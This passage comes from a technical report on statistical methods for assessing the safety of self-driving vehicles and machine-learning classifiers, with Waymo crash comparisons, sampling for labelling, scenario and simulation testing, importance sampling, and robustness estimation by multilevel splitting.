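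On this basis, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 crashes, regardless of fault, where the human benchmark predicts about 1,024. With 183 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about ±15%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Even without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate, which would be about 2.56. The reduction depends more on the city. It was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, because the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates were 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48% and made up almost half of those that remained.

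### Objections to the human benchmark

One objection to this work is that Waymo's own researchers did most of it. A source in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which used data up to September 2025, said that outside analysis would be more credible, but that the data were available and nobody else had done it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since published an outside analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. It counted only crashes serious enough for a police report, 64 of them in driverless operation, and found a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

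Another objection is to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that this average includes people who are drunk, texting or falling asleep, and asks whether a machine should have to beat an attentive driver instead. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver in other research, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Even if excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower.

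Newer cars explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. Empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure, but this also explains little of the difference. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

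Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hours its cars operate because the mileage data are annual averages. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid if the roads and operating conditions differ. The result is therefore evidence about Waymo's service on these cities' surface streets, but provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow. It also averages over many software versions.

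The same comparison is not possible for most other companies because, as IIHS notes, they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. But doubling a fleet's crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so this method cannot show whether a company's cars are safe.

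### Why deaths remain hard to count

At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, so even a record of no deaths would not quite meet the threshold. Waymo reports deaths combined with serious injuries because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

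That combined category has only about three crashes, against 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the rate is very uncertain. But even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than predicted, so a count this small can still show a large improvement.

A larger improvement in the death rate also takes far fewer miles to show. The RAND table's figure of 11 billion miles is for an improvement of only 20%. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the national rate of 2013, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that distance in about a year and a half at the same pace. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years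 without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo's growth has made that estimate out of date, but the software will still change many times over 580 million miles, and a company without a fleet has to decide on its first release with far less evidence.

### Estimating each situation separately

The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk, which its overall rate did not show. Their method, CUBICS, published in August 2026, keeps a separate count of successes r and failures s for each situation. Without prior information, it calculates

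expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is the weight that the starting assumption still has in the result. For fog at dawn or dusk, with r = 5 successes and s = 17 failures, the expected success rate is 25% and the uncertainty is 8.3%. Replacing the neutral starting assumption with a pessimistic one lowers the expected rate to 21.7%, while an optimistic one raises it to 28.3%. In clear daylight, with 4,242 observations, the same changes hardly affect the expected rate.

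A vehicle may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Errors in these estimates distort the results most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy mornings, the detector's apparent performance in fog improved noticeably.

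CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur. The overall success rate matches that of the pooled data but has 21 times the uncertainty, as if it came from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Herd and colleagues regard the pooled figure as overconfident. That criticism is fair here, since one image may show several people and the dataset's mix of weather is not the profile of any particular vehicle. It would not hold if the observations were independent draws from real use, because random sampling already reflects how often each situation occurs. The separate rates are more useful in any case, because engineers can use them to decide where to test more or restrict use.

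### Spending a small labelling budget

Unlike a crash, a classifier's wrong answer often goes unnoticed until someone checks it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows cancer. The assessor may have thousands of unlabelled inputs from real use but only enough money to label 200.

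The simplest method is to choose the 200 inputs at random, with every input equally likely to be chosen. The fraction that the classifier gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its failure probability. The method's weakness is that most labels go to inputs the classifier gets right.

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the inputs into groups, or strata, samples each separately, and weights each group's error rate by its share of use. Suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 approaches, one image each, of which 9,000 are in clear water and 1,000 in murky water. The tester labels 100 of each and finds one error in clear water and eight in murky water. The raw error rate is 9/200 = 4.5%, but this overrepresents murky water. Each labelled clear image stands for 90 approaches and each murky one for 10, so the reweighted estimate is

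(1 × 90 + 8 × 10) / 10,000 = 1.7%

Without the one error in clear water, the estimate would have been 0.8%, so a single error in the thinly sampled group can double it.

The next table shows how the split affects precision, using the error rates from the earlier fault tree (0.2% in clear water, 8.2% in murky water, 1% overall). The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

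| How the tester chooses 200 images | Errors found, on average | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2 | 0.70 |
| 180 clear, 20 murky | 2 | 0.68 |
| 100 clear, 100 murky | 8.4 | 0.49 |
| 20 clear, 180 murky | 14.8 | 0.92 |

Splitting 200 labels equally between clear and murky images is about as informative as labelling 420 images chosen by simple random sampling. Concentrating the labels on murky images finds the most errors but gives the worst estimate. The best split assigns labels in proportion to each group's share multiplied by √(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the group's error rate. In this example, the best split is 119 clear and 81 murky images, which is barely more precise than the equal split. The tester does not know θ beforehand, so a moderate split is sensible.

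Unequal-probability sampling gives every input its own chance of selection. For example, the tester can make that chance proportional to the classifier's doubt, meaning 1 minus its stated confidence. If zᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the input's chance of selection on each draw, the estimate from n draws out of N inputs is

θ̂ = (1 / nN) Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

Dividing by πᵢ gives more weight to errors that the tester was unlikely to find. Suppose the average doubt over the 10,000 images is 0.05. In a sample of 200, an error made with 60% confidence adds 0.06 percentage points to the estimate, while one made with 99% confidence adds 2.5. The estimate is unbiased, but a single confident mistake in the sample can make it far too high, and it may be too low if the sample contains none. The correction also requires knowing each image's chance of selection, which is unknown for a collection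 of hand-picked hard cases.

### Experiments with label-saving methods

Li and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the number of labels needed. The first grouped inputs into strata by the model's confidence. It took 40% of the sample from the least confident tenth of inputs and 20% from the most confident four fifths. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this reduced the variance (the square of the standard error) to between 20% and 38% of that of simple random sampling. They then trained models on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as 8 and 0. These models were confidently wrong, and the variance rose to about three to four times that of simple random sampling because, as in the split with only 20 clear images, many errors were in the group with few labels.

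Their second method, cross-entropy sampling, uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead of its confidence. It starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution of outputs closest to that of all the unlabelled data. It repeats this step until the sample reaches the labelling budget. In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and driving scenes, the variance averaged between 38% and 71% of the variance under simple random sampling. Li and colleagues summarise this as needing about half the labels. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate model.

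Later experiments found a less consistent benefit. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, compared cross-entropy sampling with simple random sampling on five image classifiers, using 200 labels each. Cross-entropy sampling was clearly more precise for only one of them. Both methods also tended to overestimate accuracy, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim. Small random samples often contain no errors. For the most accurate classifier, which was right 99.05% of the time, 18 of 30 random samples with few labels gave an accuracy estimate of 100%. With 50 labels, the chance that a sample contains no errors is 0.9905⁵⁰, or 62%.

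Guerriero and colleagues proposed DeepEST to find errors while estimating their rate. Most of its draws favour inputs suspected of causing errors, such as those with low confidence, and about a fifth are simple random draws. It then corrects the estimate for the inputs' unequal chances of selection. They report that it found 5 to 30 times more errors, but the gain depended heavily on the classifier. When it used confidence to choose inputs, DeepEST found 65 errors on one digit classifier, compared with about three for simple random sampling. On the hardest set of photographs, it found 131, compared with 57 for simple random sampling.

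Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight methods on 11 models in *DeepSample*. They judged six of the methods about equally good at estimating accuracy from 200 labels. DeepEST did worse because its focus on finding errors made its estimates more variable. A two-stage method that sampled groups unequally also did worse, because the models' confident mistakes sometimes made its estimates very inaccurate. Unequal-probability sampling with the formula above was a good compromise between estimating accuracy and finding errors. When guided by confidence, it found 70 errors on average on the digits, against 15 for simple random sampling. But simple random sampling improved most reliably as the sample grew.

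These results favour simple random sampling or a moderate stratified split if the assessor only needs the failure rate. Unequal-probability sampling is more attractive if engineers also want to learn from the errors it finds. None of the classifiers in the 2021 and 2024 experiments had an error rate near one in a thousand. At that rate, a random sample of 200 labelled inputs would contain no misclassifications 82% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate would then still be about 1.5%.

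## Testing by chosen scenarios and in simulation

Random samples of real driving contain very few crashes, so developers of automated vehicles also pick situations that look dangerous and test those, often in a simulator. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. The specialists moved tests into simulation where they could, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes hazardous. In a simulator, a developer can repeat a near-collision with a child after every software change without putting anyone at risk. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) considered testing by distance driven infeasible from SAE Level 3 upward. At Level 3, the car drives itself and a person takes over only on request.

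### Four levels of scenario

Zhao and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. For a car that cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle, they might look like this:

- **Functional:** a sentence in ordinary words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a city street".
- **Abstract:** the same content in a fixed vocabulary that software can read.
- **Logical:** parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 metres per second.
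- **Concrete:** one value for every parameter, such as a gap of 12 metres and a car that is 4 metres per second slower.

A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains far more of them than anyone can test. Ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million. To choose which cut-ins to simulate, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find which gaps and relative speeds occur. They calculated how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake in each case, then left out the trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable. They selected 36 concrete scenarios from the rest, sampling the riskiest cases most densely.

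### What developers claim and what critics reply

The main argument for choosing hard cases is that they reveal more faults per test. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. The researchers tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in, while adding errors to the truck's estimate of the other car's position. Random errors produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search for harmful errors using reinforcement learning produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a search using a generative model trained repeatedly on the least safe runs produced them in 3.1% of 300.

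Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash in use. The first search relied on position errors that were far less likely than those in the random runs. The second found more plausible errors, but in four of its nine collisions the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the planner.

Zhao and colleagues object that such testing has no clear stopping rule. Developers often measure coverage, the share of possible situations they have tested, but this depends on how finely they divide the parameters. A hundred tests, one in each cell of a 10 × 10 grid, cover 100% of that grid but only 1% of a 100 × 100 grid. Even full coverage does not give a probability of failure in use. The faults that developers find may also be like those in Adams's IBM study, each of which caused a failure only once in thousands of years.

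The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed reported no established way to tell when scenario coverage is sufficient, and some relied partly on engineering experience. The standard ISO 21448 has a stopping rule, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, but the rule is a distance to drive without a hazardous event, calculated in the same way as the failure-free mileage in the RAND report.

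In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for when to stop testing with chosen scenarios. They assume that a vehicle that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones, and they add tests until the passed tests and the similar scenarios around them cover enough to give the desired confidence. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. Their 95% confidence level therefore depends on this assumption about the software, unlike one from random sampling.

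### A model in which either approach can win

Zhao and colleagues adapt Frankl and colleagues' mathematical comparison to driving. They define the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) as the probability of failure per demand when each demand is a concrete scenario drawn from real use. In the simplest version of their model, all failures come from one fault, which a random scenario triggers with probability q. Any test that triggers the fault reveals it, and engineers then repair it completely without introducing another. The tests are independent, and both approaches use the same number of tests, t.

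After t random tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected pfs is

E[pfs] = q (1 − q)ᵗ

With chosen scenarios, the developer runs tᵢ tests of logical scenario i, each of which reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. The expected pfs is then

E[pfs] = q Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ, multiplied over all logical scenarios

If the fault is equally easy to find in every logical scenario, so that each dᵢ has the same value d, choosing scenarios is better than random testing exactly when d is greater than q. Suppose q is 0.001 and there are 1,000 tests. Random testing leaves an expected 368 failures per million scenarios, while chosen tests that each reveal the fault with probability 0.005 leave about 7. But if the chosen tests are hard in an irrelevant way, for example because they use dense traffic when the fault appears in low sun on empty roads, d might be only 0.0002, and they would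 leave 819.

The result is different for a fault that occurs in only one logical scenario. The table uses invented numbers for two such faults. The developer runs either 2,000 random tests or 100 tests in each of 20 logical scenarios. As in the example by Zhao and colleagues, the tests within each logical scenario follow real use.

| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
|---|---|---|
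| Scenario's share of real use | 0.1% | 40% |
| Chance that one test of this scenario reveals the fault | 5% | 0.5% |
| Failures per million scenarios before testing | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected after random testing | 45 | 36 |
| Expected after equal testing of all 20 scenarios | 0.3 | 1,212 |

Equal testing is better than random testing for the rare scenario, which gets 100 tests instead of about two, but worse for the common one, which gets 100 instead of about 800. It is better for scenarios that make up less than roughly 1/n of real use (5% here), where n is the number of logical scenarios.

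If one vehicle had both faults, equal testing would find more of them on average than random testing (1.39 against 1.08), but it would leave about 1,212 failures per million scenarios, compared with 82. Zhao and colleagues warn about this situation. However, a skilled developer would not test every scenario equally or choose cases at random within each one. If choosing harder cases raised the chance of revealing the common fault from 0.5% to about 4% per test, 100 chosen tests would be as likely to reveal it as 2,000 random ones.

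### Estimating a rare failure rate from hard cases

Developers can still estimate the failure rate in real use from hard cases by importance sampling, which reweights the results. As before, Op(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use, and I(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If s(x) is the probability of x in the tests, the estimate from n tests is

estimate = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where W(x) = Op(x) / s(x)

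Suppose that 0.1% of cut-ins leave a very short gap. The automated vehicle crashes in 10% of these and never in the others, so its true crash probability is 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. The tester runs 2,000 simulations, half of them with very short gaps. Each short-gap run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary run a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The tester should see about 100 crashes, which give an estimate of

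100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct answer, with a standard error of about 10%. Simple random sampling would need about 1.05 million simulations for the same precision, over 500 times as many.

The estimate depends heavily on the weights. If the software logs one of the 100 crashes as an ordinary cut-in, that crash gets a weight of 1.998 instead of 0.002, and the estimate rises to 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true value. An error in the operational profile can make the estimate too low, and running more simulations would not reveal it. If very short gaps actually make up 0.4% of cut-ins, each crash gets a quarter of its correct weight, and the estimate is a quarter of the true rate.

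The estimate can also miss failures outside the suspected hard cases. If the vehicle also crashed in 1 in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, its true crash probability would be twice as high, but there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary runs included such a crash. If the tester ran no ordinary cut-ins, the estimate could never include these crashes. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) therefore requires the test distribution to cover the same cases as the real one.

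A trip's weight is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre by the surrounding traffic. If a model of human driving overstates the probability of each of ten altered manoeuvres by 20%, the trip's weight is about six times its correct value. To limit this compounding, Liu and colleagues alter the behaviour of only one surrounding vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible. All other manoeuvres have a ratio of 1.

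### Experiments with automated cars

In a 2023 experiment, researchers drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks among virtual vehicles trained to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic, without biasing the result.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, with a similar approach. They ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban course in 936 hours of computing. The weighted crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to crash statistics, so this agreement does not independently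 test the simulator.

The system was also tested on 14 logical scenarios and passed six. In tests that concentrated on risky cases, it collided with 79% of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle edged into its path at a particular position. Autoware's developers then fixed the problem.

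The crash rate covers only the system's driving decisions. Liu and colleagues bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the rate excludes any crash caused by failing to detect them. They also demonstrated the scenario tests on a physical track with a Tesla Model 3, which passed all ten cases. Even if those cases had been a random sample, ten passes would show only that the failure probability was below 26%, with 95% confidence.

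### Comparing simulated and real outcomes

A simulator that is easier than reality lets a vehicle pass tests that it would fail on the road, while one that is harder or unrealistic leads engineers to spend time on failures that would never happen. For example, *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic for often leaving out drivers' emergency responses, which makes the simulated collisions unrealistically aggressive.

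Researchers compare simulation with reality at several stages between the sensors and the outcome. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared the vehicle's behaviour or path, and only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may make no difference to the vehicle's driving, while a small timing error can decide whether it brakes soon enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend running matching tests in simulation and reality and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail. Here is an invented example with 200 pairs:

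| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 170 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 12 |

The simulator and the track tests agree in 91% of cases, but the simulator misses a third of the 18 failures on the track, and half of the 24 failures it produces are false alarms. Its higher failure count makes it appear more cautious than it is.

Zhao and colleagues propose a check on the overall failure rate instead. In their example, a vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails the check, and running 4,000 simulations raises the confidence only to 91%. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

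They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies only to the rate in the simulator, and allowing for a simulator error of two percentage points widens it to about 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the extra simulations have not made the estimate of the real-world rate more precise.

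The check is even weaker for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will contain no failures. A simulator that never produces this failure would then match the road data perfectly. They therefore also want evidence about how the simulator was developed and the quality of its physical models.

### What an assessor should ask for

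How realistic a simulator must be depends on the claim it is used to support. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that a simulator adequate for testing planning software may be unsuitable for testing perception. The European car safety programme Euro NCAP allows idealised perception in its virtual tests, but Lambertenghi and colleagues note that such tests do not establish how robust the perception software is. Guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the conditions compared.

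An assessor who receives a claim based on chosen or simulated scenarios should therefore ask for:

- a list of the parts that were real, simulated or bypassed, and confirmation that the tested software is the version in the vehicle, since some models behave differently after engineers compress them for its computer;
- the full pass-and-fail table from paired tests, with separate results for routine cases and those close to the pass mark;
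- physical test data that the developer did not use to tune the simulator;
- the rule for choosing scenarios and, for any claimed failure rate, the source of each scenario's real-world probability;
- the largest weights in an importance-sampling estimate, and how far the result changes if the operational profile is wrong;
- a failure rate whose uncertainty includes the simulator's possible error as well as the number of runs.

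## Measuring robustness to small changes in the input

When an assessor tests a classifier on one photograph of a pipeline, the result applies only to that photograph. A robot using the classifier may later see the same pipeline in slightly dimmer light or from a few centimetres further away. Robustness tests measure how such changes affect the classifier's answer. They reuse each labelled image many times, which helps when labelled data are scarce.

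### Three questions about nearby inputs

Most robustness research starts with one input and treats every input within a fixed distance of it as a neighbour. For images, the distance is often the largest change in any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the fixed distance is 0.03, the neighbours are all the images in which no value differs from the original by more than 0.03. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for any neighbour that the classifier gets wrong, even if it arises by chance and not from an attack.

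Formal verification tries to prove that no input within the radius is an adversarial example, including inputs nobody would think to test. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out that when a counterexample exists, verification does not show whether there are few or many. They also note that the problem is NP-hard, so computing time can rise very steeply with the size of the network. Some faster methods replace the set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. This proves the input is robust if the larger set contains no wrong answers. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the wrong answers may all lie outside the true set.

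A search for adversarial examples looks for the most harmful neighbour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

where x is the input, y its correct label, δ the change, γ the radius and L a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is. By repeating the search with smaller radii, a tester can estimate how small a change is enough to cause an error. Every example found proves that the classifier can fail at that distance. An unsuccessful search proves nothing, since a better one might succeed.

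Probabilistic robustness is the share of neighbours that keep the right answer when the changes follow a stated probability distribution:

PR(x, γ) = E[ I(f(x + δ) = y) ]

Here f is the classifier, I equals 1 if the classifier's answer is y and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over random changes δ. The table shows invented results for two images.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Does any neighbour within 0.03 get a wrong answer? | Yes | Yes |
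| Smallest harmful change found | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of random neighbours that fail | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |

Verification and search give the same result for both images, although random changes cause errors 100,000 times as often for image A.

### When an unchanged answer is wrong

To exclude cases like the classifier that labels everything "dog", Dong and colleagues define robustness for a region η and a chosen label y:

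R(η, y) = ∫ I(classifier answers y) · Op(x | x in η) dx, over the region η

Robustness, R, is the probability that a classifier gives the label y to an input drawn from a small region η. Inputs are drawn according to Op(x | x in η), the operational profile within that region. If y is the region's ground truth, R is called astuteness. Suppose a robot's classifier labels an image of a valve as a pipe, and gives the same label to 99.9% of the inputs drawn from the region around that image. Its robustness for the label "pipe" is 99.9%, but its astuteness is at most 0.1%, because it can label no more than the remaining 0.1% correctly as a valve.

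People who publish robustness figures do not always distinguish robustness from astuteness. Zhang and colleagues describe probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged, but their formula compares the prediction with the correct label, so it measures astuteness. The two are equal only if the classifier gets the original input right. Some testers include only inputs that meet this condition. If a classifier gets 95% of the original images right, and 99% of the neighbours of those images keep the right answer, these testers would report 99%, but the average astuteness over all images could be as low as 94%.

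Astuteness also requires a true label for every neighbour, and nobody can label millions of altered images by hand. Testers therefore give each neighbour the original image's label. Dong and colleagues justify this with r-separation, the observation that images with different true labels in real datasets are at least 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. A neighbour within that radius should then still show the same object.

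This observation comes from existing datasets, so it may not hold for a new task. A scan with a very faint tumour might differ only slightly from the same scan without it. For medical images, a specialist should inspect a sample of the altered images and confirm that the diagnosis still applies.

### Estimating a failure chance of one in a million

Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate the share of neighbours that fail. If the true share is P, the estimate from n samples has a relative error of √((1 − P)/(nP)). With P = 0.000001 and a million samples, the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

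Multilevel splitting, which physicists developed in the 1950s, reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close each input is to failure. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues subtract the network's score for the correct class from its highest score for any other class. The result is negative when the answer is right and reaches zero at the point of failure. With 1,000 samples, the procedure is as follows:

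1. Draw 1,000 random neighbours and calculate the score of each.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of the scores reach, for example −8. Keep those 100 neighbours and discard the rest.
3. Copy the 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below −8. A standard rule for accepting steps, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, keeps the samples in their correct proportions.
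5. Find the level that the highest tenth now reach, for example −5, and repeat until the level reaches zero. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If the failure probability is one in a million, this takes six rounds with a share of one in ten each, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. If the true probability is zero, the procedure will never end, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. They then conclude that failures are probably rarer than this minimum, which is weaker than proving that there are none.

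Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, give the error of an idealised version of the method. Each round that keeps a share α of its N samples adds (1 − α)/(αN) to the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error. Here each round adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so six rounds give a relative variance of 0.054 and a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Simple sampling would need 1/(0.054 × 0.000001), or about 18.5 million runs, for the same precision.

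"Idealised" means that each round starts with fresh, independent samples from above the current level. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) call this assumption a severe limitation in practice. Real samples start as copies of one another and remain similar unless the random steps move them far enough, so the actual error will exceed 23%.

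The random steps also take computing time. Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps per sample in their main experiment. With 1,000 samples and five sets of moves between the six rounds, that would require five million runs of the network, which is less than a fourfold saving over simple sampling. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures. For a failure probability of one in a billion, splitting would need about eight million runs, while simple sampling would need about 12.3 billion to reach the same idealised error of 28%.

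They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 stated properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 of these, while simple sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion runs per property. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for simple sampling.

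The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from simple sampling. But it relies on the score to guide the samples towards failures. If a small group of failing inputs is surrounded by inputs with very safe scores, the early rounds may discard every sample near the failures.

### Pixel noise and changes that happen in use

All these estimates depend on which changes the tester allows. Random pixel noise is easy to generate but leaves out most of the changes that affect camera images. Slightly brighter light raises nearly all the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, whereas independent noise raises about half of them and lowers the rest. The chance that noise raises them all is 2^-150,528, so even a billion noisy copies would not include one uniformly brighter picture. A stronger change in brightness may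 alter each value by more than 0.03, so the picture no longer counts as a neighbour even though a person would see the same scene.

An assessor can instead describe each change by a few physical quantities, such as brightness, the width of a blur or the density of rain, and draw values for these quantities from recordings of real use. Multilevel splitting still works because Webb and colleagues place no restriction on the input distribution.

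Suppose engineers take 200 clear underwater images that the robot's classifier labels correctly and add haze like that in a particular harbour. If the classifier then mislabels 18 of them, the haze caused all 18 errors, because nothing else in the images changed. The failure rate is 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%.

The causes of errors are harder to separate in real weather data. Herd and colleagues found that a driving-image detector did much worse in fog at dawn or dusk than in clear daylight, but the images showed different people in different streets, so some of the gap may have come from darkness, distance or partly hidden people. However, a haze filter may omit some effects of real fog, such as scattered headlight beams. Altered images are therefore better for finding the cause of errors, and real images for estimating how often errors occur. Engineers should also check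 whether the classifier fails on the same scenes in artificial and real haze.

### Medical images with different lighting, equipment and staining

Clinical images change with the scanner, the lighting and the way staff prepare a sample. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor to test how such changes affect clinical software. The user answers a language model's questions about where and how the software will operate. Two further instances of the model debate which performance measures and changes are relevant, choosing the changes from a catalogue of 22 that includes blur, rotation, compression and altered colours. The program then applies the chosen changes to a 10% sample of the test images and reports the results. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop.

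In one audit, the user planned to run a prize-level melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness reduced its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor's report said the classifier would miss every third melanoma, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it misses 53%, and it missed 41% even before the change. An assessor should therefore check ModelAuditor's written conclusions against its numbers. A 10% sample may also contain few melanomas, so the drop in sensitivity should be reported with a margin of error.

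Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on real photographs with uneven lighting, off-centre lesions and distracting backgrounds. Its AUROC was more than 15% lower than on its original data. This supports the audit's general warning but does not confirm the estimated effect of brightness, because the photographs also differed in other ways.

They also trained four types of network to find cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using microscope slides from several hospitals. The next table gives each network's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on slides from the training hospitals and from a new hospital that supplied no training data. The last two columns show the results at the new hospital after retraining with altered images. One set of alterations was generic, and the other followed ModelAuditor's advice, which focused on staining and tissue preparation.

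| Network | Familiar hospitals | New hospital | New hospital, generic retraining | New hospital, targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| ResNet-152 | 99% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| VGG-19 | 99% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Vision transformer | 98% | 74% | 86% | 88% |

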